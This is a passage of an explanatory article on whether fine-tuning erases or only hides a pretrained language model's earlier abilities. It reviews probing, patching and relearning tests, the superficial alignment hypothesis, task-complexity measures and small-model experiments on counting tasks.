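# How much of a pretrained language model survives fine-tuning

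## What fine-tuning does to a model and how retention is tested

Developers build a large language model in stages. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of web text, code and scientific writing. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a smaller or narrower set of data to fit it for a task, a subject or a style of response. This usually changes the same weights that hold what the model learned in pretraining. Researchers have known since the late 1980s that training a neural network on something new can damage what it learned earlier, but they still disagree about what happens to the earlier learning in a language model.

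Suppose a law firm fine-tunes a general model on legal documents, and the model then answers chemistry questions badly that it used to answer well. The fine-tuning may have destroyed its knowledge of chemistry, in which case only further training on chemistry will restore it. Or the knowledge may still be in the weights, and the model has only learned to treat every question as a legal one. Nobody can tell which happened from the wrong answers alone.

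Real cases are often milder than this. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters went from 71.6 to 71.0 on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, after fine-tuning on German law, a drop within measurement noise. Damage can also appear in abilities nobody thought to test. In *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen 3 model with 80 billion parameters gained 0.4% on a harder version of the same exam after training on legal data, but its scores for stability across languages fell by 16.4%.

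### The kinds of further training

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine its output. During pretraining the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. For each batch of text it computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how a small change would raise or lower the error. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. In the simplest form:

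new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of each update. Nothing in the update rule preserves what the model learned earlier. If an update lowers the error on a contract but would raise it on a chemistry problem, the program still makes the update unless the batch also includes chemistry.

All training that follows pretraining is commonly called post-training. One kind, continued pretraining on a single domain, keeps the next-token objective and changes only the text. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) uses the examples of Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder, which were made by training a general base model further on large, fairly uncurated collections of mathematics or code. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead trains the model to reproduce example answers to prompts, and normally only the answer's tokens count towards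 the error. Instruction tuning is SFT on instructions and responses, which turns a base model into one that responds to requests.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. Its best-known form is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) used pairs in which the better answer came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the worse from one with 0.6 billion. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The recipe for the open model OLMo 2 in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) has the model generate 16 answers to each of 48 prompts at a time, and an automatic check determines their rewards.

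These two recipes give an idea of the proportions. (Mid-training is a last stretch of next-token training on more selective text.)

| Stage | Instella-MoE: data | Instella-MoE: peak learning rate | OLMo 2 (1 billion parameters): peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.1 trillion tokens | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | |
| Mid-training | about 100 billion tokens | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| SFT | about 2.9 million examples | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
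| DPO | 150,000 pairs | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| RL | 29,800 prompts | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Even if every SFT example for Instella-MoE had filled the maximum length of 32,768 tokens, one pass through them would come to about 95 billion tokens, or 1.3% of pretraining. The amount is small partly because good example answers are scarce and expensive. The learning rate is low because the weights already hold something worth keeping. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual fine-tuning rate 10 to 1,000 times below the average pretraining rate. The table shows that this is only a rough rule. Instella-MoE's SFT rate is 4 times smaller than the pretraining peak, and its DPO rate is 5,000 times smaller.

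How far fine-tuning moves the weights depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, explain how this works for Adam, a widely used training algorithm. Each step is roughly the size of the learning rate, however large the gradient is. The distance grows in proportion to the number of steps if they keep pointing the same way, but only with the square root of that number if they point back and forth at random. A short run at a low learning rate therefore leaves the weights close to where they began. Low-rank adaptation limits the change differently, by freezing the original weights and training a small added matrix. A small change in the weights doesn't necessarily mean a small change in what the model can do.

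### Loss of access and erasure

A capability is something a model can do on a stated range of inputs, whether or not it does so by default. Jain and colleagues compare a capability to an 8-bit adder, which can add only numbers that fit into eight bits. A representation is a pattern of numbers inside the model that encodes something about its input, such as the fact that a word names an acid. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that together carry out a particular computation.

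Forgetting is a fall in performance on earlier abilities after further training. The knowledge may still be in the model but no longer used (loss of access), or training may have destroyed it (erasure). A single accuracy score cannot distinguish the two, as Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They pretrained a small model on two sets of fictitious biographies, then fine-tuned it only on new ones. Recall of one of the old sets collapsed, then partly recovered without further training on those people, and only later declined permanently. A test at the low point would have made the facts look erased.

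### Four senses of "retained"

The claim that the legal model has kept its chemistry could mean several things. The most demanding is that the model still shows the ability by default, when a user types an ordinary question. Another is that the model fails on ordinary questions but succeeds with a better prompt, such as one that opens with worked examples. Thede and colleagues call what a model does by default WILL, and what it can do under ideal prompting CAN. The claim could also mean that no prompt works, but a researcher can still read the right information from the model's representations. Or it could mean that the ability returns after so little retraining that the model could hardly have learned it from scratch.

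A model can lose a language in the first of these senses while keeping it, for a time, in the last two. Luo and colleagues pretrained a small model on English and French and then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before the hundredth step. Its internal representations of French text held up until about the hundredth step, and until then it also recovered its French at once when French came back into the training data. After that, it recovered much less readily.

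### The tests and their limits

Prompting is the easiest test to run, and it works on models whose weights are not public. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used it in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* to test models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to supply the missing name or date, eight times. If more than half of the gradable answers were right, they counted the fact as encoded. They then asked plain questions about the same fact, in different wordings and in both directions ("Which band first played at this club?" and "Where did this band first play?"). The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25 to 33% of the facts unless they reasoned step by step before answering.

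Success under a favourable prompt is good evidence that a fact is somewhere in the model, provided that the prompt does not give the answer away and the model cannot work it out from other facts. Calderon and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in the encoding test for that reason. Failure is much weaker evidence that the fact is absent. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models. For 9% of the questions, the right answer never came up, although a classifier working on the model's internal representations ranked it above every wrong answer. All of these models had already been through post-training, so the results show how far prompting can mislead a tester, but not how much fine-tuning hid.

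The classifier in that study is a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how to run texts through the model, record the representations at some layer, and train a small classifier to predict a property from them. For the legal model, the texts might be names of compounds and the property whether each is an acid. If the probe does well on compounds outside its training set, the representations seem to contain information about which compounds are acids.

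But the probe may have learned the task from its own training examples. Hewitt and Liang checked for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word a random label, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising, and subtracted the accuracy on this control task from the accuracy on the real one. Simple linear probes tend to do better on this measure than complex ones. A harder problem is that the model may not use what the probe finds. Belinkov reports work in which probes recovered a property from models trained on data where that property didn't help with the task. So a probe could find the chemistry in the representations even if the model never used it to answer. A failed probe doesn't settle much either, because it shows only that a linear classifier cannot find the property at the chosen place in the model, as *Excess Separability* (2026)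 points out.

The natural way to assess a fine-tuned model is to compare it with other models. Jain and colleagues probed a fine-tuned story-writing model for plot twists and compared the result with those of two reference models, one that had seen twists in pretraining and one that had not. A high score is hard to interpret without the model that had not seen twists.

Researchers intervene on a model's components to find out which ones it uses. In ablation, they remove a component, for example by setting its output to zero, and see whether the model still shows the behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes activation patching as three runs of the model. The first uses a normal prompt, the second uses an altered prompt that produces a different answer, and the third repeats the altered prompt with one component's activation copied in from the normal run. If the original answer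 returns, that component carries information that matters for the answer. The same idea works between two models. *Weight Patching* (2026) compares paired models on the same input, and a researcher could copy an activation from the base model into the legal one to see whether the legal model answers chemistry questions correctly again.

Interventions can also mislead. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that their results hold for the prompts the researcher tried. It also describes backup components, which normally contribute little but take over when another component is removed. In one study it cites, the backup made up for about 70% of what was lost, so an important component could look unnecessary. Some of this compensation is a side effect of the method. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributes up to about 30%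 of it, on average, to a normalisation step inside the model that reacts to the changed size of the signal. Removing and swapping components can also give conflicting results. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that in some cases swapping in any one of several components flips the model's decision, while removing any one of them does not.

Comparing circuits before and after fine-tuning is also difficult because more than one circuit can account for the same behaviour. Finding a different circuit in the fine-tuned model therefore does not show that the mechanism changed. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires four results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Few studies of fine-tuning have produced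 all four.

A relearning test briefly retrains the model on the lost ability and measures how fast it returns. Quick recovery suggests that some of the ability survived, but a capable model learns most things quickly, so the test needs a control model that never had the ability. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned small story-writing models to leave out plot twists, then trained them to write twists again alongside a control whose pretraining data contained none. In the cleanest comparison, both models began with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the model that once had the ability reached 56% and the control 31%. After 300 steps, they were at 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control was slightly ahead. The head start looks real, but the control also gained 19 points in the first 30 steps without ever having learned twists before. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one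 sixteenth, so each is probably based on very few stories.

Liu and colleagues had no such control. Their model, Instella-MoE, fell from 77.1 to 62.8 on a school mathematics test while they trained it to handle long documents. Training it on roughly 20 billion more tokens, rich in mathematics and code, raised the score to 81.5, whereas a general mixture raised it only to 64.5. Without the control, we can't tell whether the model recovered the skill or learned it again from the new data.

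The choice of retraining text also matters. If the text contains the tested answers, recovery doesn't show that the model had retained them, so *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrains on passages about the subject that don't directly answer the test questions. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) first trained models to forget certain facts. Retraining on text about different people in the same format brought the facts back, but retraining on text about the same people in a different format did not, so a tester who had tried only the text about the same people would have wrongly concluded that the facts were gone.

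### Four accounts of what fine-tuning does

Researchers have drawn four broad conclusions from tests like these. On the selection view, pretraining supplies the abilities and fine-tuning only changes which of them the model uses. On the covering view, fine-tuning adds a small, local change (a wrapper) that transforms the output of an old ability but leaves the ability in place. On the overwriting view, fine-tuning changes weights that earlier learning depends on and so destroys part of that learning. On the creation view, post-training can give a model abilities that the base model did not have. All four can be partly true, even of one model: the legal training might draw on an existing skill at reading statutes, cover the habit of showing working in chemistry, overwrite some rarely used facts about reagents, and teach a form of legal argument that the base model could not produce.

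## The view that pretraining supplies the abilities and fine-tuning selects among them

The selection view starts from the fact that fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, as in the recipe for Instella-MoE. So little data could hardly teach a model chemistry or French, but it could teach the model when to use them. The pretraining text includes contracts, forum arguments and patient explanations, and a base model can continue a document in any of these styles. On the selection view, fine-tuning makes one of them the default. The law firm's model would still have its ability in chemistry but would have stopped using it.

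### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) stated the best-known form of this view in *LIMA* and called it the superficial alignment hypothesis. By alignment they meant the training that turns a base model into an assistant. They wrote that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". In other words, the model learns to write like a helpful expert rather than like the many other authors in its training text. They reasoned that, if this is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

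The researchers tested this by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on 1,000 examples. These included 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 200 prompts that they wrote and answered themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. The set totalled about 750,000 tokens. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with no preference optimisation or reinforcement learning.

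Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses to 300 new prompts with those of other models and marked the better one, or neither. LIMA won or tied in 43% of the comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. It also tended to beat a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves and found that 44 did what the prompt asked.

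A smaller experiment on conversation tests the hypothesis more directly. None of the 1,000 examples was a dialogue, and LIMA failed in 15 of 42 conversational turns. The team then added 30 dialogues to the examples and fine-tuned the base model again. The new version failed in 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues are far too few to teach conversation from scratch, so the base model must have supplied most of the ability. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, better answers and more varied prompts raised the quality ratings, but using up to 16 times as many similar examples did not.

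LIMA showed that a little fine-tuning could give a 2023 base model the manner of an assistant, but it is much weaker evidence about the model's knowledge. People who compare two answers respond to tone and layout as well as correctness, and the 43% result against GPT-4 includes both wins and ties. The researchers also wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves. They split into two groups to keep training and test prompts apart, but they acknowledge that the groups were in contact and shared some assumptions.

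### Prompting a base model instead of training it

If fine-tuning only selects a manner of writing, a good prompt might do the same job. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first measured how far a fine-tuned model's choice of words differs from its base model's. They had a chat model answer a question. Then, at each token of the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token.

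Across 1,000 questions, the chat model's token was the base model's most probable token 77.7% of the time and among its three most probable 92.2% of the time. The tokens that ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In an answer about a dog breed, the base model ranked the tokens for the name Chihuahua and the animal's weight first. The two models' predictions also matched more often later in the answer.

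Lin and colleagues then left out fine-tuning altogether. Their method, URIAL, puts a system prompt and the same three worked examples in front of every question. In the examples, an assistant acknowledges the question, lists the details and closes with a summary. The researchers scored the answers to 1,000 instructions for qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. With this prompt, strong base models matched or beat Mistral-7b-Instruct, which was trained with SFT, and Llama-2-70b-chat, which was trained with SFT and RL. This is better evidence for selection than LIMA, because no weights changed and three fixed examples cannot contain the answers to 1,000 different questions.

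The token comparison can understate how much fine-tuning changes, though. The base model always continues from a beginning that the chat model wrote, so the comparison does not show what it would have written after an earlier mistake of its own. A small share of tokens can also matter a great deal. In a 300-token answer, the remaining 7.8% is about 23 tokens, and one of them may be the "cannot" that turns the answer into a refusal. According to *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), LIMA and URIAL show that superficial methods can align a model to some degree, but not how much of alignment is superficial.

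Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, fit the pattern less well. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, repeated the comparison with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and much smaller models from the same family. Disagreement with an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to about 20% of tokens early in the response, then rose to around 30% and stayed there. Size alone doesn't explain this, because a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model agreed closely with the large one throughout. Much of the disagreement was over words like "wait" and "perhaps" at the start of sentences. A "wait" can lead the model to check its work, so these words may affect more than style. The researchers concluded that reasoning is less superficial than following instructions.

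### Pretraining as a ceiling

Some researchers go further and hold that post-training cannot exceed what pretraining supplied. Yang (2026), in the Stanford thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*, calls post-training methods "ultimately bounded by what pretraining provides". The evidence is an experiment much like LIMA. Yang's team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The table gives the model's scores on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500) and advanced science questions (GPQA), alongside those of a DeepSeek model of the same size trained on far more examples.

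| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (the starting point) | | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Yang's fine-tuned model, s1-32B | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 32B model | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

About half of the 1,000 examples had wrong answers, so the model was probably learning how to work through problems rather than facts about mathematics. Yang infers that the ability to reason was already in the pretrained weights.

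That inference has a gap, because Qwen's developers had already post-trained the starting model, and that post-training may have supplied part of the ability. DeepSeek's result also suggests that fine-tuning could achieve more than it did with 1,000 examples, at least on AIME. And a quick success cannot establish a limit on what training can achieve.

To test for a ceiling, a researcher has to know what the pretraining text left out. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) filtered web text down to 88 billion tokens of American elementary-school material. They trained a 5-billion-parameter model on it from scratch, along with a control model of the same size on unfiltered text, and then gave both models SFT followed by RL. Both improved on elementary-school mathematics. On harder mathematics, LittleLearner improved only modestly, while the control improved considerably more.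 Including the harder material in LittleLearner's RL questions made no difference, and putting three worked solutions in the prompt didn't help with harder problems either.

This is the best evidence for a ceiling, because the researchers controlled what the model was trained on. But LittleLearner's SFT examples came only from elementary-school material. The researchers used reward to train it on harder problems and put a few solutions in its prompts, but they never trained it on a large set of worked solutions at that level. The result shows that reward and a handful of examples could not make up for missing pretraining, but it leaves open whether fine-tuning on many worked solutions could.

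According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning the whole model to add missing skills fails unless it lasts about as long as pretraining did, and by then it is effectively continued pretraining. If so, the limit on what fine-tuning can teach is partly a matter of definition, since any training long enough to exceed it would be called pretraining.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) offers a more careful version of the claim. It treats post-training as a reweighting of the answers that the base model can already give. In its simplest form:

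new probability of an answer = old probability × weight ÷ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

An answer that had zero probability before fine-tuning stays at zero, whatever its weight. The paper adds that such an answer is out of reach only for the current base model, budget and training process. More data or a different method can bring it within reach by introducing new information. A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so in practice the answers out of reach are those too rare to appear during training. What RL can reach therefore depends on what the base model can already do on the task, as *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues.

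### Scores that keep rising and facts that are new

Zhou and colleagues had measured preferences on open-ended requests. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, turned to tasks with answers that a program or a grader can check. They fine-tuned models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples, from 100 up to 10,000 where the dataset was large enough. The tasks were mathematics, coding, following instructions and questions that need two steps of reasoning. Scores followed a power law:

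P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. Each tenfold increase in examples multiplies the score by the same factor, 10^(1/b). The curve has no threshold at which a small set of examples becomes enough, although it must eventually flatten because scores cannot exceed 100%.

They also tested LIMA's own data by fine-tuning one copy of Llama-3 8B on its 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the GSM8K copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' responses using Zhou and colleagues' prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy 0.24% of the time. This badly weakens the original evidence, because a judge can prefer the less accurate model. On the two-step questions, however, GPT-4o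 preferred the more accurate model.

Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by type. Format mistakes fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning mistakes kept falling with more examples. They take this as a sign that models do not learn all their capabilities in pretraining. But they allow that the models may have learned to apply their reasoning more effectively, which is how a supporter of the selection view would explain the result. Higher scores alone can't show whether a model has gained a new skill or is using an old one more reliably.

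Their test with new facts is harder to explain as selection. They collected 100 news events from after Llama-3's knowledge cutoff and wrote two questions about each. One asked for the fact directly, such as who had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other needed a second step, such as naming that singer's father. A version of the model already trained in two-step reasoning on older material answered 27% of the two-step questions correctly before fine-tuning on the events and 55% after. The training data included the direct questions, so the model's 81% score on them mostly reflects memorisation. But it did not include the two-step questions, which required the model to combine a new fact with an old one.

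So fine-tuning can add knowledge. Whether this refutes the hypothesis depends on how strictly one reads it. Zhou and colleagues wrote that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely" in pretraining, which is consistent with fine-tuning adding a hundred news items. Raghavendra and colleagues restated the claim without the "almost". They also said that a small number of examples can saturate performance on a task, which is stronger than the original claim that a small set can tune a model sufficiently.

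Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, accepts much of the selection view but still calls the hypothesis wrong. Under what he calls the elicitation theory, the base model holds most of the potential and post-training draws it out. He compares the base model to the chassis of a racing car, which a good team can keep all season while making the car much faster. He cites OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed essentially only the post-training.

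Lambert objects to the word "superficial". He argues that a few thousand examples can change how a model chats but don't always help with harder tasks. RL on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long reasoning, which then raises its scores on a wide range of reasoning tests. Post-training is also growing. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours for the RL that produced its R1 model, about 5% of the 2.8 million hours it had spent on pretraining, and developers now devote a larger share to RL. Lambert expects his own theory to hold only for lighter post-training. This growth also weakens the argument from scale, which relied on fine-tuning being tiny.

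### Task complexity

Part of this dispute comes from vague words. Nobody had said how small a "rather small set of examples" is, or how good a model must be to count as sufficiently tuned. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., ICML 2026) replaces both with numbers by measuring how many bits of information someone must add to a model for it to reach a given score.

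A task T, in their definition, consists of possible inputs and outputs, a probability for each input, and a rule S that scores an output. For GSM8K, the inputs are word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a program P is its average over the inputs x:

score(P) = average of S(x, P(x))

The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

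C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

Without a language model, this length is presumably enormous for GSM8K at 90%, because the program would have to contain everything needed to read English and plan a solution. The next step is to let the program use a model's weights, written θ, without counting them towards its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P using θ) ≥ δ }

The difference between the two is the information that the model contains about the task:

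I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis holds that many useful tasks have high complexity without the pretrained model and low complexity with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to set a threshold for low complexity, so they plot program length against score instead.

No procedure can find the shortest program in general. But any program that reaches the target shows that the shortest is no longer than that, so a working program gives an upper bound. The researchers counted the length of a Python script plus whatever data or weights it loads, and treated software libraries as free. They built the programs in three ways:

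- **Prompts.** The program stores a few examples, and sometimes an explanation of the task as in URIAL, and puts them in front of each question. The model itself compresses this text, so wording that it finds predictable costs few bits.
- **Data.** The program stores compressed training examples, unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions.
- **Adapter weights.** The program stores the small added matrices of a low-rank adaptation, normally at 16 bits per number.

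Researchers had offered three separate arguments for the hypothesis, namely that a prompt is enough, that a few examples are enough, and that a change to a few parameters is enough. Counting the bits each one requires puts all three on the same scale. In the tests, prompts gave the best scores at the shortest lengths, training data at middle lengths, and adapters at the longest.

The table shows what programs of different lengths achieved with pretrained models before any post-training. The models' starting scores on GSM8K, with an empty prompt, ranged from 2.6% to 29.6%.

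| Pretrained model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | about 1.2 × 10⁶ bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | 5 × 10⁶ bits (625 kilobytes) | 67.6%, its best |
| SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) | GSM8K | 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (about 6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4%, its best |
| Olmo3-7B | English to French | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.43 BLEU, up from 22.63 |

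(BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one.)

The program in the first row is only 545 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph. The scripts for the prompt methods take up 3,704 bits, so if this program is a prompt, as its length suggests, only about 650 bits remain for the examples. That is too few to hold a method for solving word problems, so the 32-billion-parameter model must have been able to solve most of these problems already. Its starting score was probably low at least partly because it wasn't giving the kind of answer the test required.

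SmolLM3 is probably not a counterexample, even though it needed gigabytes to reach its best score. The measured figure of 5 × 10¹⁰ bits is only an upper bound on the complexity. It is almost exactly the size of three billion weights at 16 bits each, so the program at the plateau is in effect a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. A much shorter program should be able to do nearly the same. The GSM8K training data take up only about 3 × 10⁷ bits, and a program that stored the data and repeated the fine-tuning would produce the same weights, provided the run was exactly repeatable. The true complexity is therefore probably more than a thousand times lower than the measured figure.

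These curves also answer much of the objection from rising scores, because a model can need little added information to do a task fairly well and far more to do it very well. Zhou and colleagues looked at how far a model gets with very little added information, and Raghavendra and colleagues looked at how much more it takes to go higher. Olmo3-32B reaches 72.2% with half a kilobyte and 78.4% with 151 kilobytes, and the researchers could not improve substantially on that even with their largest programs.

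Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models before and after post-training. The best GSM8K score they could get from SmolLM3 rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and its score on a test of following precise instructions rose from 49.6% to 70.5%. Program length also mattered much less after post-training, as programs longer than about 10⁴ bits (1.25 kilobytes) added little. They interpret this to mean that post-training makes abilities from pretraining much easier to reach.

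That interpretation fits the selection view, but the comparison does not separate selection from new learning. Post-training for both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included training data for these two tasks, which could explain part of the effect. SmolLM3 also went through 3.2 trillion tokens of mid-training between pretraining and post-training, and its post-training used another 37.5 billion. With that much new data, some of the 24-point gain on GSM8K could come from skills learned after pretraining.

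### Short programs and forgetting

Task complexity doesn't support the assumption, often made by people who hold the selection view, that fine-tuning leaves the abilities it doesn't select intact. If a short program is enough to make a model perform a task well, the model nearly had that ability already. But this doesn't show what the program does to the rest of the model, because the scoring rule covers only that task. A program's length limits how much information it can add but not how much it can destroy, since one line of code can set every weight in a model to zero.

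Whether the base model survives therefore depends on how the short program works. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so deleting it restores the base model, as does removing a detachable adapter. A program that fine-tunes the whole model on a few compressed examples may be just as short, but it can change every weight. Luo and colleagues' small bilingual model lost its French after fine-tuning on English, even though it had little new to learn from that training.

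Researchers could use the same measure to study forgetting. For the law firm's model, they would look for the shortest program that reaches the old chemistry score, first with the base model's weights and then with the legal model's. If the legal model needs just a few hundred extra bits, such as a better prompt, it has only lost access to the knowledge. If every working program they find has to contain a large part of a chemistry course, fine-tuning has probably erased the knowledge, though someone could later find a shorter program that overturns this conclusion.

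## The view that fine-tuning covers old abilities without removing them

The selection view is about the abilities that fine-tuning brings out, not what happens to the rest, such as the chemistry that the law firm's model no longer shows. On the covering view, those other abilities stay in the weights nearly unchanged, beneath what Jain and colleagues named a "wrapper". They looked for wrappers in models small enough to analyze in detail.

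One reason to expect wrappers is that a small adjustment near the output may be enough to give the right answers on the fine-tuning data. Once it does, the gradient shrinks towards zero, so the earlier layers change little. Removing the old ability wouldn't lower the error any further.

### Capabilities, relevance and wrappers

Jain and colleagues split each input into a part that identifies the task ("count the a's") and a part that holds the data (the string of letters). A model M has a capability C if, for every input x that calls for C, a linear classifier can read the right answer from at least one layer l:

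Read_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d)

Here x_d is the data part of the input, and f_C is the function that gives the right answer. Under this definition, the answer doesn't have to reach the output. If a model's middle layers work out the number of a's but the model prints something else, it still has the capability, although its user would say it can no longer count. The paper's main conclusion, that "fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying model capabilities", relies on this definition.

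Fine-tuning can build on an old capability by adding a function g that turns the old answer into the new one:

new answer = g(f_C(x_d))

An old capability is strongly relevant to a new task if using it gives the right answer across the whole task, and weakly relevant if it gives the right answer only on the examples used for fine-tuning. The paper's example is the task of continuing a film review in the same spirit. Recognising the reviewer's opinion is strongly relevant to this task, but spotting negative words is only weakly relevant, because a review that begins "The movie was definitely not bad" may be favourable.

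When the model had a weakly relevant capability, the researchers could often find a few components in its later half that seemed to carry out g. In such cases, they call g a wrapper. If the old performance returns after they remove the wrapper or undo it with further training, they say the capability has revived.

### Models whose abilities are known

Nobody has a complete list of what a large language model can do, so it is hard to show that fine-tuning has removed an ability. Jain and colleagues therefore worked mostly with two kinds of small model whose original abilities they knew.

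Some of the models came from Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), a compiler that translates a readable program into the weights of a transformer, the standard design for language models, without any training. Operations on single tokens become ordinary neural layers, and operations that gather information from several tokens become attention heads. One example program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. A layer marks each x with 1 and every other token with 0, and an attention head then averages the marks.

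Because the researchers wrote the program, they know what each component does and can use that knowledge to check an interpretability method. But the compiled model is less realistic, because the compiler reserves a separate space inside it for every variable, while trained networks seem to pack many features into the same space. Lindner and colleagues say only that training could in principle produce such weights.

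The other models learned their abilities from artificial data. Jain and colleagues generated strings of letters with a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that replace symbols with other symbols at random until only letters remain. Each example began with a marker for the task and the letter it applied to, followed by 250 letters and the answer. They trained transformers with about 3 million parameters on five tasks that involved counting or locating letters. They controlled how often pretraining asked about each letter, and therefore how much of the fine-tuning task a model could already do.

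### Counting a's and counting b's

In the main experiment, the base model can count a's and fine-tuning trains it to count b's. The researchers deliberately gave each fine-tuning string exactly one more b than a's, so a string with 3 a's has 4 b's. The model could get 4 by learning to count b's, or by continuing to count a's and adding 1. In the notation above, f_C is the number of a's and g(n) = n + 1.

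The two methods give the same answers on every fine-tuning string, so the researchers also tested the models on strings without the cue. If such a string has 3 a's and 6 b's, a model that counts a's and adds 1 answers 4, which is wrong.

The table gives accuracy on strings without the cue, before and after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning used the paper's "medium" learning rate, a tenth of the average rate in pretraining.

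| Share of pretraining questions about b's | Fine-tuning strings with the cue | Counting a's, before and after | Counting b's, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | 100% → 10.2% | 27.1% → 99.8% |
| 0.1% | all | 100% → 17.5% | 27.1% → 0% |
| 30% | none | 100% → 97.5% | 99.9% → 100% |
| 30% | all | 100% → 41.2% | 99.9% → 19.6% |

The model that had rarely seen questions about b's learned the shortcut when every training example contained the cue. It counted b's with 100% accuracy on strings with the cue and 0% on strings without it. When trained without the cue, it learned to count b's properly but then answered most questions about a's wrongly.

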